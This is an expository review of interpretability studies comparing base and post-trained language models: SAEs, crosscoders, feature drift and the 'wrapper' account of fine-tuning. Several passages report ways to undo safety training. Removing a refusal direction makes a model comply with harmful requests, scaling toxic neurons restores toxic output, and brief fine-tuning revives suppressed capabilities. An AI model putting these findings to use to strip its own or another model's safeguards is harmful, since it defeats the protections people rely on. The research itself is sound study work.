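Of published tests, the hybrid also comes closest to feeding base activations into a chat model's layers, but it can't show how much of each layer's change is inherited from earlier layers and how much is new. The later chat layers still process the base activations with their own weights and can reproduce part of the chat behaviour from them.

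An average over all tokens can hide changes at template tokens. If ten of the 1,000 tokens in a conversation belong to the template, they have a weight of 1%, and a comparison on plain text leaves them out altogether. A large difference at these positions may be partly unsurprising, since many base models' pretraining data contained few such markers, so pretraining did little to develop useful activations for them.

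*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that when a model has been fine-tuned on one narrow subject, the average difference between its activations before and after fine-tuning, measured on the first few tokens of a text, can reveal the subject. The same analysis showed no clear trace of chat training when applied to base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The only exception was one position in Qwen3, where the difference pointed to seven Chinese tokens that might relate to chat. Chat training covers many subjects, so its effects may not add up to one recognisable direction. The activations could still differ in ways that this method doesn't detect.

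### Measurements after preference training

Few studies follow the change through the stages of post-training. G. and Lindsey did so for the predictions of OLMo-3 32B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The base model's predictions were no more certain on its own text than on other models' text. After SFT, they were more certain on its own text, but only when the template marked that text as the assistant's turn. After DPO, they were more certain on its own text in any format, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks widened the difference. Preference training such as DPO may therefore extend changes beyond the template in which SFT introduced them. These results measure the model's output, so they don't show which layers changed.

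*Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, by Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), compares fine-tuned models layer by layer, but only with one another and not with the model they started from. The researchers used several methods to train copies of the instruct version of Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions written by a larger model. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them, and applied it only to the attention matrices. The MLP weights were therefore the same in every model, so any difference in what the MLPs added to the residual stream came from differences in their inputs.

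On 100 GSM8K prompts, CKA between the model trained with SFT and one trained with a reward-weighted variant of SFT was above 0.99 at every layer. The model trained with DPO was much less similar to two others, one trained with a modified SFT loss and one with offline GRPO, which weights each solution by how it compares with other solutions to the same problem. In both comparisons, CKA started near 0.93 and fell to about 0.45 from layer 25 of 36 onwards.

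The DPO model may have changed less than the others, although the paper presents this result as a late-layer collapse caused by DPO. Its weight update was about 13 times smaller than the others', and it was trained with a learning rate ten times lower and on far fewer examples. In one set of tests, it scored 94.2% on GSM8K, close to the starting model's 94.0%, while the models trained with SFT and offline GRPO fell to about 87%. Comparing each model with the starting model at every layer would show which of them changed.

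The middle layers may change little under DPO. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) trained crosscoders on activations from three middle layers of several models, taken before and after preference training. For Llama 3.2 3B with DPO, the crosscoder explained 77.6% of the variance in the original model's activations and 77.0% in the trained model's. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 89.6% and 89.5%. One dictionary can therefore describe both versions of a model about equally well, but this doesn't rule out changes in the representations, because the crosscoder learned from both versions and can give a feature a different direction in each. About 95% of its features were inactive by the end of training, so it may also have missed rarer differences.

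## What changes at the level of sparse features

Cosine similarity and CKA compare whole activations, so they can't show which concepts changed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show this roughly, because it rewrites each activation as a short list of active features. In studies that use SAEs, one trained on a base model usually reconstructs the chat model's activations almost as well as the base model's, but the two models often activate different features on the same token.

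### Reusing a base model's dictionary

To run the test, a researcher trains an SAE on the base model's activations at one layer and freezes it. The chat model then reads some text, and the SAE encodes and reconstructs the chat activations from the same layer. The usual measure of error is the fraction of variance unexplained:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_i \|h_i - \hat h_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|h_i - \mu\|^2}$$

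Here $h_i$ is an activation, $\hat h_i$ is its reconstruction and $\mu$ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always guessing the average. SAEs make some error even on the model they were trained on, so the increase in FVU from the base model to the chat model is the informative number.

Researchers also insert the reconstructions into the chat model as it runs and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They compare which features are active in each model on the same token to see whether the two models use the dictionary the same way.

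A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out new features. A frozen SAE has no entry for a feature the base model lacked, so the feature can only appear as extra error or as a combination of old features. A rare new feature would barely affect the average error. For example, one that is active on one token in 1,000 and accounts for 5% of the variance there adds 0.005 percentage points to the FVU.

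### Mistral, Qwen and the Gemma exception

Kissane and colleagues ran the first well-known version of this test in 2024, on the middle layers of three small models. Base SAEs transferred to the chat versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5 0.5B. When the researchers inserted the reconstructions into the Mistral chat model, the base SAE gave nearly the same prediction loss as an SAE trained on the chat model, although it activated more features per token. They excluded outlier tokens, which SAEs trained on one model failed to reconstruct in the other, so the comparison omitted a known weakness of the base SAE.

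A reconstruction can make the model's predictions worse and still score well on prediction loss. The Mistral chat model's loss was 1.70 when the model was intact and 10.37 with the layer's activations set to zero. On a scale where 10.37 is 0% and 1.70 is 100%, a reconstruction that raised the loss by 0.2 would score about 98%. The main tests also used ordinary text without a chat template, and both SAEs reconstructed instruction data less well.

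The base SAE did not transfer to the chat version of the first-generation Gemma 2B, probably because that chat model's weights differ from the base model's by an unusually large amount. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* followed up on this with the two fine-tuned models whose cosines appeared earlier, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on mathematics and a version of Gemma's chat model fine-tuned on Python code.

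| Base SAE applied to | Variance explained | Loss added by the SAE | Features that never fired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.76% |
| Mistral-7B mathematics model | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.64% |
| Gemma 2B base | 0.97 | 0.51 | 48.1% |
| Gemma 2B Python model | −10.27 | 4.21 | 0.1% |

A variance explained of −10.27 means that the squared error was more than 11 times the error from always guessing the average activation. Nearly half of the features in the Gemma dictionary were inactive on the base model and became active on the Python model, though only weakly. The Mistral SAE's explained variance fell by 10 percentage points with almost no extra prediction loss, so the additional variance it missed had little effect on next-token prediction for this text.

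The project also measured whether features fired on the same tokens before and after fine-tuning. It sampled up to 1,000 commonly active features per pair and correlated their activations over 256,000 tokens. The average correlation was 0.958 for Mistral and 0.39 for Gemma. About a tenth of the Gemma features still correlated above 0.8, which suggests that some features can survive even when the dictionary as a whole fails.

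The exception seems specific to that release, because base SAEs did transfer in both sizes of Gemma 2 that Galichin and colleagues tested.

### Feature drift in six model pairs

Galichin and colleagues trained SAEs for the same six base models in which they had counted low cosines. Each SAE had 65,536 features, learned from 2 billion tokens of web text, and kept only the 100 most active features on each token. This design is called TopK, and it replaces the penalty on feature activity with a fixed quota. The researchers then changed the text and the model one at a time:

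| Model | Text | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Web text | Starting point |
| Base | Chat conversations | About 5% higher |
| Chat | Chat conversations | Another 2–3% higher |

Galichin and colleagues found a total degradation of 7–8%, or about 9% when they compared the base SAEs with SAEs trained on the chat models. It is unclear from the paper whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Most of the degradation came from switching to conversations, which the base SAEs were not trained on, and a small part came from switching models. Qwen2.5 showed minimal degradation at every step, which they attribute to the large amount of conversation in the Qwen base models' pretraining data.

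The comparison with chat SAEs doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either, because those SAEs were trained on chat conversations as well as on the chat model's activations. Training an SAE on the base model's activations from the same kind of conversations would separate the two effects. The chat SAEs were also trained on only a quarter as many tokens, so the 9% gap might have been larger with equal training.

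The researchers next turned to the 13% to 17% of web-text tokens where the base–chat cosine was below 0.9. If SAEs transferred only because the activations were similar, they should fail there. The first of two ratios tests this by comparing the reconstruction error with the distance between the models:

$$\text{Explained Ratio} = \frac{\text{MSE}(h^{\text{chat}}, \hat h^{\text{chat}})}{\text{MSE}(h^{\text{chat}}, h^{\text{base}})}$$

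MSE is mean squared error. A value below 1 means the base SAE's reconstruction is closer to the chat activation than the base activation is. The value was between 0.3 and 0.7 across models and layers.

This threshold is easier to pass on tokens with a low cosine, because the denominator is larger. If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.9, the squared distance between them is 20% of their squared length, so an SAE with a squared error of 10% of the squared length would score 0.5. Still, the result rules out the idea that the SAEs work only where the two models' activations nearly coincide.

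The Intersection Ratio compares the sets of active features, $F^{\text{base}}$ and $F^{\text{chat}}$:

$$\text{Intersection Ratio} = \frac{|F^{\text{base}} \cap F^{\text{chat}}|}{|F^{\text{base}} \cup F^{\text{chat}}|}$$

The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either, ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. This ratio is lower than the fraction of each model's active features that are shared. If each model has 100 active features, a ratio of 0.1 means that they share about 18, and 0.5 means about 67.

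Galichin and colleagues call this pattern feature drift. They describe fine-tuning as leaving the dictionary usable but changing when its features activate. For example, a base model might have a feature for legal warnings that fires inside contracts. After post-training, earlier layers might also write that feature's direction into the residual stream at the end of a risky medical question. The frozen SAE would detect the feature there and reconstruct the activation well, even though the base model never used it in that context.

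The paper treats low feature overlap as evidence of systematic drift because the SAEs still reconstruct well, but an SAE can often reconstruct similar vectors with different sets of features. A dictionary with 65,536 entries for a few thousand coordinates can contain many near-duplicates, and a modest change in the activation can replace one with another. The paper does not report how much the features overlap after changes of the same size in arbitrary directions, or between two unrelated tokens within the base model. Without such a baseline, we can't tell whether an overlap of 18 features in 100 is unusual.

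### How sensitive features are to small changes

Chopra found a sharper contrast between activations and features in Gemma 3 1B. Chopra computed the cosine between the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, and did the same for its feature values, using a frozen SAE with 262,144 features. After training on 2,000 MultiNLI examples, the cosine at layer 22 was 0.960 for the activations and 0.557 for the features. (The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the features, without explaining the difference.) If every active feature had the same strength, a cosine of 0.557 would mean that the model had replaced about 44% of its active features.

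The drop is smaller in earlier layers. For MultiNLI, the feature cosine was 0.874 at layer 7 and 0.830 at layer 13. For GSM8K and tool calling, the cosine was slightly higher at layer 13 than at layer 7, although the activations had moved further by layer 13. Chopra started with a chat model and used an SAE from that model, so these numbers measure the effect of further fine-tuning a chat model.

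The feature cosine could fall without much change in what the model represents, for example because of the threshold that Chopra's SAEs apply. If a feature has a threshold of 5 and its signal falls from 5.1 to 4.9, its output falls from 5.1 to 0. Near-duplicate features can have the same effect. If part of an activation moves from one feature to another whose direction has a cosine of 0.95 with the first, that part of the reconstruction turns by only 18°, but its feature values no longer match at all.

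The remaining mechanism, which does not depend on sparsity, is that an SAE subtracts a learned offset before it encodes an activation. This can remove much of the component that all tokens share. By the formula used earlier for outlier dimensions, removing a shared component with 91% of the squared length would by itself lower the cosine from 0.960 to 0.557. Chopra did not report centred cosines, so the contrast could partly come from the shared component inflating the raw cosine rather than from anything specific to features.

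Chopra did not run a random control, which would help separate real reorganisation from this sensitivity. Such a control would move each original activation in a random direction, by the same distance that fine-tuning moved it, and then recompute the feature cosine. In the feature-switching test described earlier, the nudges followed only the main directions of the fine-tuning change, and Chopra compared those directions only with one another.

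Those nudges also differ in size. Chopra scaled each one to the typical movement along its direction, so the direction with the most variance got the largest nudge. At layer 7, this top direction held 68% to 89% of the variance, so its nudge was at least 1.5 to 2.9 times as long as any other, depending on the task. The directions Chopra flagged for switching unusually many features included the top direction in every task at both layers analysed. It may have been flagged partly because larger nudges switch more features.

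A random direction could be too weak a control. A random change equal to 28% of an activation's length, spread over 1,152 coordinates, typically moves the activation by only 0.8% of its length along any given feature. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* discusses a similar problem in a test of causal effects, where random vectors may fall in directions that later layers barely use, and uses the difference between two of the model's own activations instead. Such differences, rescaled to the size of the fine-tuning change, would make a stricter control for Chopra's result.

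Chopra's own numbers offer a partial check. If the size of the change determined how many features switched, a higher activation cosine should go with a higher feature cosine. At layer 22, it often doesn't:

| Fine-tuning task | Training examples | Activation cosine | Feature cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |
| GSM8K | 400 | 0.975 | 0.793 |
| WildJailbreak | 400 | 0.984 | 0.762 |
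| MultiNLI | 400 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| GSM8K | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| MultiNLI | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

After 400 examples, safety training on WildJailbreak had changed the activations less than tool-calling training had, but its feature cosine was much lower. This suggests that the direction of the change matters as well as its size, as expected if fine-tuning targeted particular features. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Chopra measured each task on different texts, and some texts may have more features close to their thresholds or a larger shared component. The tool-calling test also used only 13 texts.

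A high activation cosine doesn't determine how much a model's features have changed. The Mistral mathematics model had an activation cosine of 0.965, about the same as in Chopra's MultiNLI result, but its individual features kept an average correlation of 0.958. The two measures weight features differently. A correlation over thousands of tokens depends mostly on the tokens where a feature is strong, so a feature switching on and off near its threshold barely lowers it. The Mistral test also used ordinary text instead of the text the model was fine-tuned on.

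The size of the dictionary can also affect which features seem to change. Chopra had a language model sort the most frequently switched features by topic, including a category for features unrelated to the task. For tool calling at layer 22, that category made up 42.5% of the listed features with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries, but 12% with one of 262,144. Because the activations were the same in both cases, these results are weak evidence for Chopra's claim that fine-tuning disrupts unrelated features.

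### Crosscoders and features found only in the chat model

A frozen base SAE is biased towards finding reuse, since it can only describe chat activations in terms of base features. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models. It reads the base and chat activations for the same token, computes a single value $f_j$ for each feature, and reconstructs each model's activation with a separate set of directions:

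$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the chat model, training should shrink its base direction towards zero. Researchers therefore classify features by comparing the lengths of the two directions. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, uses the ratio

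$$R_j = \frac{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|}$$

A value near 0.5 indicates that both models have the feature, a value near 1 that only the base model has it, and a value near 0 that only the chat model has it.

Early crosscoders seemed to find many chat-only features. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 and showed that most of these features were artefacts of training. It counts a feature as chat-only if its base direction is at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, which corresponds to $R_j$ below about 0.17. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 such features.

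The artefacts come from the L1 penalty, which keeps most features inactive. For each feature, the penalty is

$$f_j\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

The sparsity penalty can remove a weak base direction, an error the paper calls Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 2 units to the chat activation and 0.5 to the base activation, with $f_j = 1$ and a penalty weight of 1. The crosscoder then minimises $(2-x)^2 + (0.5-y)^2 + x + y$, where $x$ and $y$ are the lengths of the chat and base directions. The best solution is $x = 1.5$ and $y = 0$. The true ratio of base length to total length is 0.2, just outside the chat-only range, but the trained crosscoder gives 0.

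In Latent Decoupling, the crosscoder splits a concept shared by the base and chat models into a separate feature for each. The L1 penalty doesn't discourage this, because it is the same for one shared feature with two directions as for a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with one direction each. Researchers found pairs of this kind whose directions had a cosine similarity of 1.

They detected both errors by measuring how well each supposedly chat-only direction explained the base model's activations. If the direction explained part of what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct in the base model, the crosscoder had shrunk away the base direction. If it explained part of the base reconstruction, other features already represented the same concept. Most of the 3,176 features failed at least one of these checks.

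The proposed remedy is BatchTopK, which sets a quota of active features for a whole batch of inputs and lets the number vary between inputs. Without a penalty on length, training does not push a weak base direction to zero. The quota also discourages splitting a shared concept, since that uses two places instead of one. Most of the chat-only features in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed both checks. Later work has adopted BatchTopK, including *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which cites these artefacts as its reason for avoiding the L1 penalty.

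The surviving features have recognisable meanings. One fires when the user states something false, and another when the user asks about the model's own experiences or emotions. Others respond to jokes, requests for a particular length, questions with missing information and several grounds for refusal.

Chat-specific features also affect behaviour. The researchers added features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining chat layers and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. They split the 3,176 features that the BatchTopK crosscoder rated most chat-specific into two halves. The more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap on the first nine response tokens tested, and the other half closed 6%. All the crosscoder's features together closed 78% of the gap on those tokens but only 59% over full responses, where the part of the chat activation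 that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. The crosscoder's features therefore miss much of the difference between the two models.

Crosscoders can also miss new features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders are biased against features that belong to only one model, because a shared feature reduces the error on both models at once. The paper tries to correct this by reserving parts of the dictionary for each model. Because one bias creates false chat-only features and another hides real ones, the number of chat-only features a crosscoder finds is a poor estimate of how many new features post-training created.

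### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

SAEs and crosscoders are designed to find features that are active on only some inputs. Fine-tuning can also add a nearly constant shift to the model's activations on all text. *Narrow Finetuning* looked for such shifts in 33 models, each trained on something narrow. Most had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had learned to give dangerous advice, play a word-guessing game or express a love of cats.

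The method needs no dictionary. The researchers ran 10,000 unrelated web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions. They inserted each average into a prompt to see which words the model associated with it, and also added it to the model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false baking advice, the associated words included "Culinary", and with the average added, the model wrote about cakes when asked for a joke about a physicist.

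To test whether these clues were informative, the researchers gave them to a GPT-5 agent that had to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send five prompts to the models. It identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the 33 models. An agent without the clues did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The traces seem to be a form of overfitting. Every training document shared a subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When the researchers replaced the part of the activation along this shift with the base model's value, predictions of the fine-tuning documents got worse in all three models tested, while predictions of ordinary text improved in two. Adding one ordinary document for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts of ordinary and training text, the agent could no longer identify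 the subject reliably, though some models also learned the false facts less well.

Overfitting to one subject would also explain why the same method found no clear trace of ordinary chat tuning. That negative result is limited, though, because the researchers didn't have the developers' training data and used a public chat dataset instead. The model that judged whether words were relevant also had only a generic description of chat tuning, and "relevant to chat" is much vaguer than "relevant to baking".

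In another test, the researchers compared the original base models with chat models that had also learned false facts. The activation difference then included the effects of all the chat tuning, but the agent identified the false facts about as well as before. A short, narrow round of training can therefore change activations more consistently than the much broader chat tuning does, so results from single-task fine-tuning, including Chopra's, may not show what chat tuning does.

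### New features or old features reused

Whether post-training creates features depends partly on what counts as a new one. In feature drift, a feature keeps its direction but becomes active in different contexts. A crosscoder can't detect this drift because it compares the two models only on the same token. If the chat model activates one of the base model's directions on a token where the base model doesn't, the crosscoder can classify the feature as chat-only. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts* acknowledges this limitation and leaves it as an open problem.

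To test whether a chat-only feature is new, one could search the base model's SAE for a feature with nearly the same direction. If there is one, and it fires on some other kind of text in the base model, the chat model has reused it. If there is no such feature, and the base model's activations hardly vary along that direction on a large and varied corpus, the chat-only feature is more likely to be new.

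The evidence for reuse is stronger for the bulk of the activation. SAEs trained on base models leave only slightly more variance unexplained in chat models, across three model families and on both conversations and web text. Galichin and colleagues cite studies that found directions in base models for specific behaviours of fine-tuned models, such as the tendency of reasoning models to backtrack.

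The claim that fine-tuning reuses old features is hard to disprove if any combination of them counts as reuse. In Galichin and colleagues' study of refusal, the best combination of 64 features from the base model's SAE had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the direction that controls refusal, yet removing that combination still made the model comply with most harmful requests. One could call the refusal direction a recombination of old features or a new direction that the old dictionary describes badly. The reconstruction results are compatible with both descriptions, because a single direction that matters on few tokens adds almost nothing to the average error.

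Monitoring a chat model with a base model's SAE can also mean relying on outdated feature labels. People label features by reading the texts that activate them. If post-training changes which texts activate a feature, its old label can be wrong even though the SAE reconstructs the chat model's activations accurately. Checking the labels requires reading the texts that activate each feature in the chat model.

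## The claim that fine-tuning wraps existing capabilities

The wrapper claim is that fine-tuning leaves the base model's capabilities in place and adds a small transformation, called a wrapper, that changes when or how they appear in the output. Feature drift, in which a chat model uses the base model's features in new contexts, fits this broader claim. The high similarity of base and chat activations also seems to support it, but experiments that remove, copy or retrain parts of a model test it much more directly.

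### Three parts of the claim

Jain and colleagues define a capability by what can be read from a model's activations, whether or not it appears in the output. They split each input into a part that identifies the task and a part $x_d$ that contains the data. A model has the capability $f$ on a set of inputs if a linear readout at some layer gives $f(x_d)$ for every input in the set. For example, a model that refuses to name the capital of France still has the capability if a linear probe can read "Paris" from one of its layers.

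Fine-tuning then turns $f$ into $g \circ f$, so the model computes $f$ and applies $g$ to the result. Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper when they can trace it to specific components, such as a few neurons in the second half of the network.

The wrapper claim combines three statements: the fine-tuned model still computes $f$ (survival), $g$ is small (small size), and a little further training brings the old behaviour back (revival). Survival doesn't imply small size, because a model could keep $f$ while fine-tuning reorganises much of the rest. Revival doesn't imply survival, because a model could lose $f$ and relearn it quickly from related skills. Revival is therefore good evidence of survival only if it is faster than learning $f$ for the first time. The limit on the size of $g$ matters most, because without it every fine-tuned model would count as a wrapped version of its base model.

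### The superficial alignment hypothesis

People often confuse the wrapper claim with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is about what a model learns from its training data. *LIMA* (2023) states that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that post-training teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format. To test this, the researchers collected 1,000 varied prompts with responses in a consistent style.

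Later work achieved similar results by training only a small fraction of the parameters, or by carefully prompting an unmodified base model. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such results show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of post-training is superficial.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put the results on one scale. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and scores at least $\delta$:

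$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

One version of the hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes short programs sufficient for many tasks that would otherwise need very long ones. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, programs as small as 151 kilobytes gave strong performance on some of the tasks tested. Even the smallest of those models is about 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, or about 40,000 times the size of a 151-kilobyte program.

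A short program can still cause a large internal change. One type of program in the study contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs, which can change every weight. The superficial alignment hypothesis could therefore be true of a model even if its activations changed a lot. The wrapper claim could also be true when the hypothesis is false, if a model needed millions of examples to learn a simple $g$.

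### Counting letters in synthetic models

Jain and colleagues needed models whose capabilities they knew exactly. They built some with Tracr, a library that converts a program into transformer weights. They trained others on five families of counting and indexing tasks, using strings from a formal grammar with one token to specify the task and another to specify the letter it applied to.

In the main experiment, a model that could count the letter a learned to count the letter b. The researchers planted a shortcut in up to 100% of the fine-tuning strings by giving them exactly one more b than a. A model could then get the right answer by counting a's ($f$) and adding 1 ($g$). Test strings without this pattern showed whether the model relied on the shortcut.

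The result depended on how often the model had counted b's during pretraining. If b was the letter to count in only 0.1% of the pretraining examples, the fine-tuned model did well only when the shortcut worked. If the model had often counted b's, it learned to count them properly during fine-tuning, even when most of the fine-tuning strings contained the shortcut.

To look for a wrapper, Jain and colleagues took the models that had rarely seen b and searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the counting of a's. At the smaller of two learning rates, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and lowered accuracy on b's. The search was likely to find some neurons with this effect because it selected for them, but the small number needed is good evidence of a small wrapper. In most conditions, linear probes could also still read the number of a's from the intermediate layers,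 which supports the claim that the old ability survived fine-tuning.

The revival test consisted of training the fine-tuned models to count a's again. The control was a model that had learned to count b's in pretraining and had to learn to count a's.

| Starting model | Steps to count a's well |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, b common in pretraining | 100–1,000 |
| Fine-tuned, b rare in pretraining | About 3,000 |
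| Control | About 4,500, at the larger learning rate only |

The models with the clearest wrappers, for which b had been rare in training before fine-tuning, took two-thirds as long as the control to revive the original ability. Revival was much faster in models for which b had been common, but there fine-tuning had mostly strengthened an existing ability to count b's. The best evidence that wrappers are small therefore comes from different conditions than the best evidence for revival. The control was a demanding comparison, though, because it could already count a letter.

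### When the old capability did change

The old capability changed only at the larger learning rate, a tenth of the pretraining average, where probes for the number of a's became less accurate in the models that had rarely seen b. In the Tracr models, attention moved away from the a's only if the fine-tuning data contained no shortcut. With the shortcut, counting a's was still useful, and the model kept attending to them.

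Whether the old capability survives may therefore depend partly on the design of the experiment. Training tends to preserve the capability when a shortcut relies on it, and real post-training data may not contain such a shortcut. However, the Tracr models kept attending to the a's at the smaller learning rate, a hundredth of the pretraining average, even without a shortcut.

Jain and colleagues repeated the test on small language models that write children's stories. These models had learned to include features such as foreshadowing or a plot twist on request, and the researchers fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists. At the smaller learning rate, none of the methods removed much of the information about twists that probes could detect in the activations. Fine-tuning at the larger rate removed more of it.

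They then trained the models to write twists again and used GPT-3.5 to count the stories that had one. The control had never seen a twist in pretraining. The fairest comparison is with the models fine-tuned by filtering combined with randomisation, because they started at the same level as the control:

| Training steps | Filtering and randomisation (two learning rates) | Control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
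| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

Since the control started at 12%, GPT-3.5 probably misclassified some ordinary stories as having twists. By this measure, fine-tuning had reduced twists to the level of a model that had never learned them, but they came back faster than the control learned them. The control reached 31% in 30 steps, so a quick return would mean little without that comparison.

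Jain and colleagues conclude that developers could accidentally remove a model's safety training when they fine-tune it for an unrelated purpose. This worry depends on further fine-tuning reviving capabilities that the safety training had suppressed, and it would remain even if the safety training had changed the model more deeply than a wrapper would.

### Entity tracking before and after fine-tuning

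*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies a natural-language task in a full-sized model, LLaMA-7B. The prompt states which object is in each of seven boxes ("The apple is in Box F"), then ends with "Box F contains the", and the model has to supply "apple". Chance accuracy is 14%.

The researchers first looked for the circuit, the attention heads that together perform the task. They replaced the signals between heads with signals from a prompt about different boxes and objects, and kept the heads where this most reduced the probability of the right answer. After pruning, 72 heads remained. These heads scored 66%, the same as the full model, when every other head gave only its average output.

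They then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from LLaMA-7B. Vicuna was trained on users' conversations with a chatbot. Goat and FLoat were both trained on arithmetic, Goat with LoRA and FLoat by updating all its weights.

| Model | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of the 72 heads | Share of full accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
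| Goat | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Prakash and colleagues also found that the heads had the same functions in all four models. Some detect the right box's position in the list, others pass that position to the last token, and a final group uses it to find the object and copy its name.

This is strong evidence that the original circuit survives fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning changes little. The 72 heads recover 89% of Goat's accuracy largely because LLaMA-7B could already do most of the task. Goat's accuracy is 16 percentage points higher than LLaMA-7B's, and the original heads account for 7 of those points. In FLoat, they account for 6 points of the improvement. More than half of the improvement therefore needed components outside the original circuit.

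When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including all or nearly all of the original 72. The added heads did the same jobs as the old ones. Some of the growth could come from the researchers' choice of cut-off, because their method ranks heads but doesn't determine how many to keep. Still, about a hundred extra heads are hard to describe as a thin layer on top of an unchanged capability, so the paper's word "enhances" fits better than "wraps".

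To find out where the improvement arose, the researchers copied the outputs of groups of heads from Goat and FLoat into LLaMA-7B while it processed the same prompt. Copying the output of the heads that fetch the object raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned models. Copying the output of the heads that carry the position also helped. This shows that the base model can use the fine-tuned heads' output, so the models still largely share their coordinate axes. The result is less informative about where the improvement arose, because the heads that fetch the object come last in the circuit, and their output already contains the answer and would reflect any earlier improvement.

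Vicuna is the only chat model of the three fine-tuned models, and its accuracy on the task barely changed. The evidence that fine-tuning strengthens a circuit therefore comes from arithmetic training. Prakash and colleagues also caution that they studied one task and three models.

### Preference training and toxic text

Preference training can alter a model's behaviour a great deal while changing each weight only slightly. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make the 24-layer GPT-2 medium write less toxic text. They prepared 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and training converged after about 6,000. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

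Their explanation relies on how an MLP layer works. Ignoring constant terms, its output is a sum of fixed value vectors $v_i$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The key vector $k_i$ determines how strongly the input $x$ activates the $i$-th neuron, and $\sigma$ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings most negative values close to 0. The researchers trained a linear probe for toxicity and looked for value vectors that pointed in a similar direction. Many of these vectors made insults or swear words more likely.

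DPO hardly changed the toxic vectors. Every parameter of the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But the toxic neurons were less active because DPO had taught the model to add a nearly constant offset to the residual stream, which moved the activations away from the region where the toxic key vectors respond. The offset came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers.

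Lee and colleagues then multiplied seven of the toxic key vectors by 10. The toxicity score returned to 0.458, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. The toxic behaviour came back without any training, which supports the claim that the capability survived DPO. The result is weaker evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the larger keys also make these neurons about ten times as active whenever they respond. That could raise toxicity regardless of how DPO had lowered it.

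*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested the mechanism more directly in several models. The researchers set the toxic neurons in each original model to the activity they had after DPO and changed nothing else. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. The toxic vectors are still in the model after DPO, but most of the reduction came from changes other than avoiding them.

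Another difference is that DPO spread its change to GPT-2 over many layers, whereas the wrappers in Jain and colleagues' models were a few neurons in the second half of the network. Lee and colleagues suggest that the training objective causes this difference, but they didn't test it. DPO penalises the model for moving away from its original predictions, which may favour many small changes over a large local one, and supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

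### Factual knowledge in base and chat models

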